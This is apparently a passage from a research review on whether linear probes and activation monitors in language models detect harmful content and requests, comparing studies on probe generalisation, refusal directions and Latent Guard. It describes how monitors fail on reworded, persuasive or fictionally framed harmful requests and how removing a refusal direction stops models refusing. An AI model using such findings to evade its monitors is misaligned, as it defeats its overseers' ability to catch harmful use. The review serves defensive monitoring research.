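| Sentiment | Transferred probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Jailbreaks | Word counts | 0.982 | no jailbreaks left | 0.828 |
| Jailbreaks | Transferred probe | 0.934 | no jailbreaks left | 0.778 |

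The toxicity probe clearly detects more than a list of bad words. It did as well as before on messages without the top 50 words, though this test puts word counts at a disadvantage because Lee and Kondor chose the words with the most weight in the word-count classifier. When the vocabulary was similar, the probe lost 10 points and word counts lost 20, so the probe probably also relied on vocabulary, but less. For jailbreaks, there is no sign that the probe adds anything to word counts, which beat it even on the test with similar vocabulary.

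### Fifty-five categories and one harmless dataset

In the largest comparison of categories, probes for hate did not outperform probes for harms with less distinctive language, though they should if wording makes hateful content easy to detect. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained the 55 subcategory probes mentioned earlier on Llama 3.1 8B, covering harms such as racial hate, weapons, data theft and employment scams. Each probe learned to tell 10 harmful prompts from 10 prompts in Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions such as requests for recipes or summaries. Test accuracy averaged 0.90 and varied little by subcategory.

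These figures can't show which harms are easier to read. The harmful prompts all come from CategoricalHarmfulQA and the harmless ones all come from Alpaca, so every probe can succeed by telling the two datasets apart. For example, one of the 55 harmful subcategories is tax planning, listed under "tailored financial advice". Requests for help with tax planning are usually harmless, but a probe can still distinguish them from Alpaca prompts.

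Suppose, for example, that the first number in an activation depends on the source dataset (0 for Alpaca, 4 for the harmful dataset) and the second measures harm.

| Text | Activation | Score from a hate probe, w = (4, 2), b = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instruction | (0, 0) | −10 |
| Hateful request from the training source | (4, 2) | 10 |
| Harmless request in the style of the training source | (4, 0) | 6 |
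| Hateful request from another source | (0, 2) | −6 |

Subtracting the Alpaca mean from the mean of the hateful requests gives the weights (4, 2), and b = −10 puts the threshold halfway between the two means. This probe classifies its own dataset perfectly, but it flags a harmless request in the familiar style and misses a hateful one in a different style. A tax-planning probe would have weights of (4, 0) and would also be perfect on its own data, even though it doesn't measure harm.

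Shah and colleagues' results on other datasets fit this explanation. They combined the 55 probes by taking the highest score, then tested the combination on 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65, compared with 0.50 for labelling every prompt harmless. The combination didn't flag most of the maths problems, and the errors were mostly harmful prompts that none of the 55 probes flagged, especially in the first and last layers. Because the test used only the highest score, it doesn't measure accuracy on individual categories either.

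The test sets were also tiny. Shah and colleagues held out 10% of the data, which is two prompts for one subcategory if they split the data by prompt. If they split it by token, the probe was trained on other tokens from the same prompts it was tested on.

For a sample of subcategories, they also ranked the words that each probe scored highest in 300 prompts from another dataset. The weapons and data theft probes shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "spokesman" and the place names Halifax and Fairfield. The remaining word was "terrorism" for weapons and "hardware" for data theft. The list for racial hate contained "quantify", "better" and "than", but no slurs. Some results were more sensible. For instance, the employment scam probe highlighted "confidential company databases" in a prompt that the researchers had written to cover several harms.

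The 55 probes also pointed in nearly the same direction. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. Shah and colleagues interpret this as evidence that harmful subcategories share a direction. That may be partly true, and steering the model along this direction did make it much less likely to comply with harmful prompts. But 55 probes that all learned to recognise Alpaca prompts would also point the same way, as (4, 2) and (4, 0) nearly do in the example. Comparing the subcategories with harmless prompts from the same source would distinguish between the two explanations.

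### The same contrast in an untrained model

If a probe succeeds on a model that has learned nothing, it can't be relying on the model's understanding of harm. Maruyama and Pace tested this with 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, saved at different points in its training. They published the work as an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, where an automated filter rejected it under a rule against text written with a language model's help. It has therefore probably had little scrutiny, but they released their code and data.

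One study used seven categories from the BeaverTails dataset: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. The probe for each category was the difference between the model's mean activations on about 1,000 harmful prompts and on prompts from Alpaca. The AUROC was about 0.9 or higher for every category, even at the start of the model's training, when its weights were almost random. Random weights still give each token its own vector, so a probe can learn which tokens are typical of BeaverTails. The AUROC curves for the seven categories largely overlapped throughout training.

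A language model then rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at the early checkpoints. It rose again unevenly as training went on, and was high for all categories by the final versions of the model. Violence and privacy recovered earlier than the other categories. The later recovery of hate speech might be expected if its detection depends heavily on particular words.

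A further test separated wording from sentence form, using existing collections in which researchers had replaced a prompt's harmful content with something harmless but kept its structure. On these, the untrained model's AUROC was between about 0.5 and 0.7, and it improved with training much as one would expect if the model were learning about harm. In another version, the harmless prompts had new phrasing and sentence structure, and high scores reappeared early in training because rewriting only one side of the comparison had given the probe a new surface cue.

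Maruyama and Pace also trained probes on random labels 20 times. The mean AUROC on the real labels was 0.51, about chance, but at later checkpoints individual runs scored far above or below that. They attribute this to small imbalances in the labels that happen to match strong directions in the activations. A developer who runs a random-label control once could therefore get a misleading result.

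### What pairing changes

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, took their categories from the same source as Shah and colleagues but did not use Alpaca as the contrast. They built 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of 11 categories. In one pair, the harmful prompt is a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors, and the harmless prompt is a request for a plan to grow heirloom tomatoes. The difference of means over such pairs can't reflect whether a prompt came from Alpaca.

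They wanted to know what remains of each category once the harm that all categories share is gone. They computed a general harm direction from pairs in every category, and removed it from each category's own direction:

category residual = v − (v·g)g

Here v is the difference of means for the category, and g is the general direction scaled to length 1. If g is (1, 0) and the hate direction is (3, 2), the residual is (0, 2). They then gave three models harmless instructions, added a residual to the activations while each model read an instruction, and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. If the answer switched from no to yes, the residual carried some information about harm.

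The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. Malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect. The order of the 11 categories was very similar across the models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

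With paired prompts, hateful content stands out, and financial advice, which includes tax planning, drops to the bottom. But the study measured how added directions change a model's answers, not how accurately a probe detects each harm. A category with a weak residual may still be easy to detect along the general harm direction. Park and colleagues also scaled every residual to the same length before adding it, so the effects don't show how much category-specific information there was originally.

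Two features of the pairs complicate the result for hate. First, Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so harm and refusal always occurred together. They can be separated, however. In Qwen, the hate residual raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. Second, paired prompts can match in topic and form but differ in tone. One harmful prompt asks for a post mocking an ethnic group as subhuman, while its partner asks for a post celebrating an ethnic group's contributions. The residual for hate may therefore partly represent hostility, which also occurs in harmless text such as an angry restaurant review.

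*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that classifiers that counted words or short strings of characters had AUROCs of 0.976 to 0.987 on broad data. On one set of matched pairs, the same classifiers scored 0.535 to 0.567, barely better than guessing.

The harmful members of different pairs evidently still share wording that a text classifier can learn. When the researchers trained text classifiers on some matched pairs and tested them on others, AUROC rose to between 0.865 and 0.955 across four sets. With this training, activations gave no measurable advantage over text for the three models tested on the first set of pairs. The original failure came from training on broad data, where topic and source were easier to learn than the differences within a pair.

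### Self-harm posts

Detecting self-harm content differs from detecting hateful or violent content because many of the posts come from people in distress, and the aim is often to find someone who needs help. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* applies linear probes to social media posts from two datasets. It uses 200 posts labelled as self-harm and 200 without any sensitive content from X-Sensitive, and 600 posts from SH-Detection, half of them about self-harm. It fits a logistic regression probe to the last token's activation at every layer of four small models.

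The best AUROC was 0.817 on X-Sensitive and 0.972 on SH-Detection. On both datasets, the signal was strongest in the last or second-to-last layer, which the study reports as 93% to 97% of the model's depth. This is later than the middle layers that worked best for general harm in OLMo, possibly because the probe reads only the last token, where the model has to combine everything in the post. A layer chosen for one kind of harm may therefore not suit another.

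The method of fitting the probe mattered more here than in the medical comparison described earlier. The study reports how far apart the two groups are along the difference of means, as Cohen's d, which is the gap between their average scores divided by the typical spread within a group. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, this implies

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The table compares the AUROC this formula gives with the reported AUROC of the logistic regression probe.

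| Model | X-Sensitive: logistic regression | X-Sensitive: implied by d | SH-Detection: logistic regression | SH-Detection: implied by d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

For Qwen and the two Llama models, the methods would perform about equally well. For Gemma, the difference of means would lose 13 to 17 points. The study suggests that Gemma spreads the signal over many dimensions, which logistic regression can combine. The implied figures are rough and probably a little high, because the same posts were used to compute the direction and measure the gap.

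The large difference between the datasets is harder to interpret. The study attributes it to corpus differences, such as more figurative language in X-Sensitive and cleaner labels in SH-Detection. Neither dataset had a text baseline, so the 0.972 on SH-Detection could come mostly from explicit phrases. Word counts might separate many posts like the one whose writer claims the courage to "off myself" from harmless ones like "done with the stress".

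On X-Sensitive, the probes mostly missed self-harm posts with figurative language, references to pop culture, or a news or legal context. Their false alarms included mental health advocacy and descriptions of someone else's crisis. Both kinds of error suggest that the probes followed explicit crisis vocabulary more closely than the labels did. But some of the labels are debatable. A news report about self-harm can count as self-harm content in this dataset, while a third-person account of a crisis may not. A service looking for users in danger would want to ignore the news report and might want to follow up on the account of the crisis. A platform hiding distressing material might want the opposite, so the two would need probes trained on different labels.

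### Detectors without labelled examples

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it can learn the quirks of its dataset. A detector that needs no labels avoids this problem. Each MLP in a language model has thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes one number and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether such neurons could detect harmful text directly. An AI agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and what they contribute to the model's output.

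The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the neurons could not have learned to tell the datasets apart, their advantage over keyword search is evidence that the model's internal state contains useful information beyond the presence of alarming words. Trained classifiers may do better because they combine more information or because they also learn to recognise which dataset a text came from. Testing the neurons and the classifiers on text from new sources would help show how much each explanation contributes.

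Researchers have long doubted that single neurons are useful detectors, because a neuron often activates on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that what a neuron adds to the residual stream is more consistent than the inputs that activate it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron with a clear output can still activate on harmless text. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so using it to detect hacking tools would also flag text about the Gospel's author.

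### When vocabulary misleads

Words alone don't always show whether a message is hateful. Some writers use coded terms that seem innocent to outsiders. Offensive words can also appear in messages that aren't hateful, as when members of a group use a reclaimed slur among themselves or a victim quotes the abuse they received. Lee and Kondor don't report separate results for these cases in their toxicity tests, nor do Maruyama and Pace in their hate speech category, so the evidence on how well probes handle them is indirect.

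The most relevant result on coded language comes from Maruyama and Pace, who tested probes on prompts rewritten to use uncommon synonyms, indirect phrasing and obscure slang. Probes on the fully trained model still had high AUROCs, which suggests that a probe trained on explicit hate can recognise some unfamiliar wording. But a language model rewrote the prompts, and it presumably used terms that models already know. If a community invents a code after the monitored model's training ends, and the surrounding text doesn't reveal its meaning, the model can't represent the message as hateful and a probe can't detect it.

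Reclaimed slurs are difficult for another reason. The same sentence can be friendly from a speaker who belongs to the group and abusive from one who doesn't. As with the medical records, if nothing in the conversation indicates who is speaking, a monitor that reads only the conversation can't distinguish the two cases.

The text usually shows whether abuse is being quoted, but whether a probe can use that information may depend on which tokens it reads. In "He shouted that we were vermin", the activation at "vermin" can already reflect that someone is reporting an insult. In "'You are vermin,' he shouted at us", it can't, unless earlier messages or the opening quotation mark reveal the quotation, because "he shouted at us" comes afterwards and attention copies information only from earlier tokens. Without those clues, a probe that takes the highest score over all tokens will score "vermin"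 as it would a direct insult. A probe that reads the last token could tell the two apart if the model represents the difference linearly and the training data include quoted abuse labelled as harmless.

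## Requests for harmful help

A request for help with a crime can consist entirely of ordinary words. "How do I get into a house while the owners are away?" contains no slur or threat, and a house-sitter who lost the key might ask the same thing. A probe therefore can't reliably detect such requests from vocabulary alone, and researchers disagree about whether probes detect anything more. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes miss most harmful requests from datasets they were not trained on. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that a single direction fitted to 200 examples also detects harmful requests from new sources. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) reports that the probes that catch the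 most harmful requests mainly track whether the model is about to refuse.

### High accuracy on familiar data only

Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token's activation in the last layer. They paired one harmful dataset with one harmless dataset, held back a fifth of the examples for testing, and got over 98% accuracy for every pairing and model. They then trained probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. The table gives the percentage classified correctly for four of their seven models.

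| Model | Harmful training data | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.6 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8 | 90.6 | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
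| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Each unseen dataset contains either only harmful or only harmless requests, so accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench is the detection rate, and errors on Dolly are false alarms. The Llama 70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly requests but only 0.4% of the harmful AdvBench ones.

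Sentence form probably explains part of this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe could learn to label questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, and would then label nearly everything in AdvBench as harmless. But Dolly also contains many questions, and the probes labeled most of those as harmless, so they must have learned something else about the training data too.

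On familiar data, a naive Bayes classifier did almost as well as the probes. It adds up the evidence from each word or short phrase, and it scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may use the same surface patterns. They don't report how the classifier did on the unseen datasets, so we can't tell whether the probes generalised better than it did.

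When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a request was safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of requests correctly on every dataset, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes therefore failed because of what they had learned to detect.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless, while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original requests and tested them on the rewrites. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the rewrites, which kept the harmless content but changed the phrasing. These are the accuracies with Alpaca as the harmless training data:

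| Model | Harmful training data | Familiar data | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

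The correct label for a rewrite is "harmless", so accuracy on rewrites is the share that the probe passed. An accuracy of 20.6% means that the probe flagged 79.4% of them. Over all the models and datasets in this experiment, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless rewrites. (In one caption Wang and colleagues describe accuracy on the rewrites as high, but their figures and the rest of their argument show the opposite.)

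The probes clearly respond to the form of a request, but they may also respond to harm. Suppose a probe scores Alpaca requests at about −10, the harmless rewrites at 2 and the harmful originals at 8. A threshold of zero would flag every rewrite, even though the probe scores every harmful original higher. Wang and colleagues report no AUROC for originals against rewrites, so their results don't rule out that the probes also respond to harm. Maruyama and Pace measured AUROC on similar pairs, and it improved over the course of OLMo's training.

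The recovery on paraphrased rewrites is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase the harmful originals. A probe that labels anything in an unfamiliar form as harmless would score close to 100% on harmless paraphrases and miss harmful ones. The low detection rates on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that some of these probes behave this way.

On XSTest, the probes flagged between 40% and 80% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process". This result is easier to interpret because a real user might well ask such questions, and nobody had rewritten them to resemble the training data.

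### One direction for several sources

Llorente-Saguer got a much more favourable result with less training data. For each of 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, after removing the punctuation at the end of each request. In Llorente-Saguer's copies of the data, every AdvBench request ended with a punctuation mark and almost no Alpaca request did, so a classifier that checked only this had an AUROC above 0.99. If Wang and colleagues left such marks in, their probes could easily have picked them up, since the probes read the last token. The harmless rewrites would have kept the same marks.

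To turn a request into one vector, Llorente-Saguer takes the largest value of each entry over all tokens. This differs from taking the largest probe score, since each entry can come from a different token. The fitting method then looks for the weights w that maximise

average of sigmoid(w·(x − y)) over all pairs

where x is the vector for a harmful request and y the vector for a harmless one. Each pair contributes nearly 1 if the harmful request scores much higher and nearly 0 if it scores much lower, so the average is a smooth version of AUROC.

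Across the 12 models, the mean AUROC was 0.982, and the direction detected 79.7% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. The difference of means had almost the same AUROC, 0.975, but detected only 70.6%. The AUROCs by source were:

| Harmful requests | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (other requests from the training source) | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
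| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The direction was not fitted on HarmBench, JailbreakBench or XSTest, so it did generalise to new sources. The 79.7% comes from a less demanding, mixed test set, in which 370 of the 670 harmful requests were from AdvBench and 500 of the 750 harmless ones were from Alpaca. It would probably be lower on new sources alone.

Llorente-Saguer compared the direction with several safety classifiers and with how improbable each request was under the model, but not with word counts. *The Entanglement Wall*, by Dominik Schwarz, partly fills this gap. The word-count and character-count classifiers mentioned earlier learned from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests, then ranked AdvBench requests above XSTest requests with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. Llorente-Saguer's direction scored 0.998 on the same kind of comparison. Wording alone accounts for most of the AUROC, though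 the activations may still add a lot at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The direction can also depend on the version of the model. For Gemma 3, a direction fitted before instruction training detected 17.5% of harmful requests in the instruction-tuned model at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 75.1% for a newly fitted one. In the other three model families, the older direction did nearly as well as the new one.

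### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Chat models have usually learned to refuse harmful requests, so a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may be detecting that the model is about to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a refusal direction by taking the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing that direction from the activations makes models stop refusing, and adding it makes them refuse harmless requests.

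Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Before a chat model replies, the software adds a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The two natural places to probe are therefore the last token of the instruction, when the model has just processed the whole request, and the last token before the reply, when it is about to generate its first word.

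Zhao and colleagues computed two average activations at each position, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless average. Just before the reply, both groups were closer to the average that matched the model's behaviour.

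To test causation, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Adding the direction from the last instruction token to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Since refusals often begin with "No", this could mean that the model still judged the request harmless or that the direction made negative replies more likely. Their conference slides support the second explanation, because they show the refusal direction changing the answer for a harmful request from "Certainly" to "No". Under either explanation, the two directions have different effects, and in Llama 2 they were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1.

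*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports in its summary that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. A monitor that reads the refusal direction may therefore work similarly for many kinds of harm, even if the model represents those harms differently.

Zhao and colleagues turned the signal at the last instruction token into a monitor called Latent Guard. Its score is

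average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, and the monitor flags a request if the score is at least zero. At each layer this is a linear score on the activation after scaling it to length 1, so Latent Guard is closely related to a difference-of-means probe. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusal, it classified 75% correctly, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate language model trained to classify unsafe text.

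Llorente-Saguer's results support the separation. The study includes versions of each model from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, and the AUROC for detecting harmful requests in these versions was within 0.003 of the original model's. The direction used for detection must therefore have been detecting something other than the plan to refuse.

In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer also compared the direction from the largest-value method with the direction from the last token before the reply. At the same layer, they were about 73° apart, but each still had an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00 on the other kind of activations. Movement along one direction has a component about 30% as large along the other, since cos 73° ≈ 0.3. This can be enough for a good ranking if little else varies along that second direction. So a high AUROC doesn't show that a probe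 has found the model's one representation of harm. The direction the fitting method finds depends partly on how tokens are combined.

### Whether the probe follows the model's decision

Mishra and colleagues tested these claims on 15 chat models from four developers, with up to 32 billion parameters. They treat a probe's score as a mixture:

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

"Judgment" is the model's assessment of the request, and "plan" is its tendency to refuse. A probe with a large b can detect harm well on ordinary data, because models refuse most plainly harmful requests. But rewording a request so that the model no longer plans to refuse it also lowers the probe's score.

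Accuracy can't tell the two parts apart, so Mishra and colleagues used the requests on which models disagree. Take four requests, of which model A refuses only 1 and 2, and model B refuses only 3 and 4. Suppose a text classifier gives them the scores 4, 2, 3 and 1. As a predictor of A's refusals, it ranks three of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. As a predictor of B's, it ranks one pair correctly, for 0.25. The disagreement statistic is

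Π = (AUROC of A's probe for A's refusals) + (AUROC of B's probe for B's refusals) − 1

For the text classifier, this is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0. Any score that is the same for both models gives zero, however well it detects harm. If each model's probe gave the highest scores to that model's own refusals, Π would be 1. In practice it stays well below 1 because Mishra and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which mislabels some replies. The model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal word is a nearly pure measure of the plan, but even it gave a Π of only 0.45 on one test set and 0.49 on another.

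For the original Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 just before the reply. The instruction-token score partly predicted which harmful requests a model refused, with an AUROC of 0.71. But a word-count classifier that didn't use the model's activations reached 0.62, and Latent Guard's AUROC fell to 0.59 when Mishra and colleagues compared only requests that equally many other models refused. The same comparison gave 0.76 for the score taken just before the reply. This confirms Zhao and colleagues' separation in many more models, although Π would also be zero if all 15 models shared a plan to refuse.

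The new test is useful because the original clustering result had a weakness in its labels. Zhao and colleagues labeled harmful requests as refused or accepted at the instruction token by running the models without the tokens that normally follow the user's message. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that removing those tokens mostly made the replies incoherent and did not make the models more willing to help. For Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, largely because the count included replies that did not comply.

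### Detecting reworded requests

Mishra and colleagues' activation monitors all had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on familiar kinds of data, so the researchers built a harder test of 2,248 requests reworded to suggest the wrong label. Some are harmful requests with changed phrasing, a respectable-sounding justification or an elaborate fictional setting. Others are harmless requests with a similar setting or an alarming word.

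They compared each monitor with the model's own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. If a model refused 24 of the harmless requests, they set the monitor's threshold so that it also flagged 24. These are the medians over the 15 models:

| Method | Training examples per class | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, last instruction token | 100 | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, last token before the reply | 100 | 0.78 | 44% |
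| Linear probe, last instruction token | 2,000 | 0.81 | 32% |
| Word counts | 2,000 | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence vectors from a small language model | 2,000 | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Separately trained | 0.81 | 40% |
| The model's own refusal | – | – | 32% |

The classifier based on word counts ranked requests by harmfulness better than the original Latent Guard did in every model. It had 20 times as many training examples, but this isn't the main reason, since Latent Guard's AUROC rose only to 0.65 when Mishra and colleagues gave it the same 2,000 examples per class. A trained linear probe did better than the word-count classifier but tied with the one based on sentence vectors. So a probe at the last instruction token seems to detect roughly what a decent text classifier can learn from the same examples.

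The linear probe had a clear advantage only on harmful requests with a persuasive justification. Its AUROC on these was 0.11 higher than that of a logistic regression on the sentence vectors, and it was ahead in all 15 models. But the probe needed 2,000 examples per class to achieve this, whereas Latent Guard's accuracy fell sharply on these requests however many examples it had.

Just before the reply, the original Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of harmful requests, while the models refused a median of 32%. The typical gain within a model was smaller, at 7 percentage points, because the two medians come from different models. Mishra and colleagues break the gain into two parts. At the medians, Latent Guard missed 6% of the harmful requests that the model refused, which subtracts 0.32 × 0.06 ≈ 0.02 from the gain, and caught 18% of those the model answered, which adds 0.68 × 0.18 ≈ 0.12.

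A developer wants a monitor to catch requests that receive harmful help, but most of these "answered" requests had not received any. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that the phrase search had counted as answers, only 13 gave such help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in unusual words. The monitor was therefore often detecting refusals that the phrase search had missed. However, the audit didn't sample specifically from requests that the monitor flagged, and a smaller check of those found some full compliance, so the share of flagged requests that received harmful help is still uncertain.

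With more training data, the linear probe at the later position lost its advantage over refusal. The advantage fell from 8 points with 100 examples per class to 3 points with 500, and with 2,000 the probe did 2.5 points worse than refusal. Its disagreement statistic also fell from 0.25 to 0.12, so the probe became worse at catching reworded requests as it became more independent of the model's decision. More harm labels should improve a probe that reads a judgment of harm, so these results also suggest that the later position encodes a plan.

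Mishra and colleagues found the same pattern across the 38 "readers" they compared, each a combination of a scoring method, a training set and a reading position. Every reader with Π of at least 0.25 beat refusal by 4 to 10 points. Those with Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points, and no reader had a Π between these values. This supports the claim in the paper's title, but refusals were counted with a phrase search, and a more accurate count would make refusal harder for every monitor to beat.

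One harmless request shows how the positions differ. It asks for synonyms of "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay's opening paragraph. Llama 3 8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it as harmful only at the last instruction token, apparently because of the word "murder". When Latent Guard was applied to Gemma 3 12B, which refused the request, it flagged it only at the position just before the reply, matching the model's mistaken refusal.

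Training can reduce such false alarms. Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe on 2,000 examples per class, including many harmless requests with alarming words. When they set thresholds using only harmless requests of that kind, the probe caught 47 percentage points more harmful requests than refusal did. The sentence-vector classifiers trained on the same examples gained little from them, so the activations did help. But with that threshold, the probe also flagged 59% of the harmless requests in elaborate fictional settings, while the models refused only 4% of these.

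### Bad thresholds or bad rankings

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, whereas Llorente-Saguer mainly measured ranking. A probe can rank requests well on new data even if the scores have shifted and the old threshold no longer works. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that detection rates at a fixed threshold can vary widely between datasets. Fomin left out each of 17 datasets in turn, trained linear probes on the rest, and tested them on the one left out. With Llama 3.1 8B and a threshold of 0.5, the probes detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench.

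We can check how much of Wang and colleagues' collapse a bad threshold could explain. Suppose a probe flags a share f of harmless requests and a share t of harmful ones. Every harmful request it misses then ranks below every harmless request it flags, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

The Llama 70B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4% of Dolly prompts and 0.4% of AdvBench prompts as harmful, so its AUROC was at most 1 − 0.054 × 0.996 ≈ 0.95. None of their 14 probes has a higher limit on HarmBench or AdvBench. Llorente-Saguer's average AUROCs were 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.992 on AdvBench, with Alpaca instead of Dolly as the harmless prompts. A shifted threshold could therefore account for most of the difference between the two sets of results, but their probes were probably also worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones.

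Fomin's other results support the same conclusion. Ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset appears in both the training and the test data, gave an AUROC of 0.996. Leaving out whole datasets reduced it to 0.912. Ordinary cross-validation therefore overstates generalisation, though Mishra and colleagues cite Fomin as saying that leave-one-dataset-out tests do. The 0.912 combines scores from 17 probes, so shifts between their scales may lower it. Most of the datasets contain jailbreaks or instructions hidden in documents, rather than plain requests for harmful help.

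Thresholds also explain why Latent Guard clearly beat Llama Guard 3 in Zhao and colleagues' test on persuasion but lost to it in Mishra and colleagues' test. A score of 75% on harmful requests alone doesn't show how many harmless requests the monitor would flag. At its published threshold, Latent Guard was close to chance at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests with the same fictional settings. When Mishra and colleagues compared AUROC on persuasive requests, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.12 higher than Latent Guard.

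### Which examples the probe learns from and faces

The choice of data matters more than any other difference between the studies. Llorente-Saguer measured an AUROC of 0.959 for the Latent Guard probe on ordinary benchmarks, and Mishra and colleagues measured 0.62 on their reworded requests, although the two studies used different models. Llama Guard 3, a text monitor, fell from 0.994 to 0.811 between the same two tests. Reworded requests are therefore hard for text monitors too, but the probe's AUROC fell much further.

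*The Entanglement Wall* shows how much depends on the harmless examples. Schwarz closely followed Llorente-Saguer's recipe, using the difference of means and the largest value of each entry, on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Ranking AdvBench above XSTest, the probes had AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999. On 70 matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests, this fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. (Mishra and colleagues cite a range of 0.59 to 0.69 for this result, which doesn't match the paper's figures and may come from an earlier version.)

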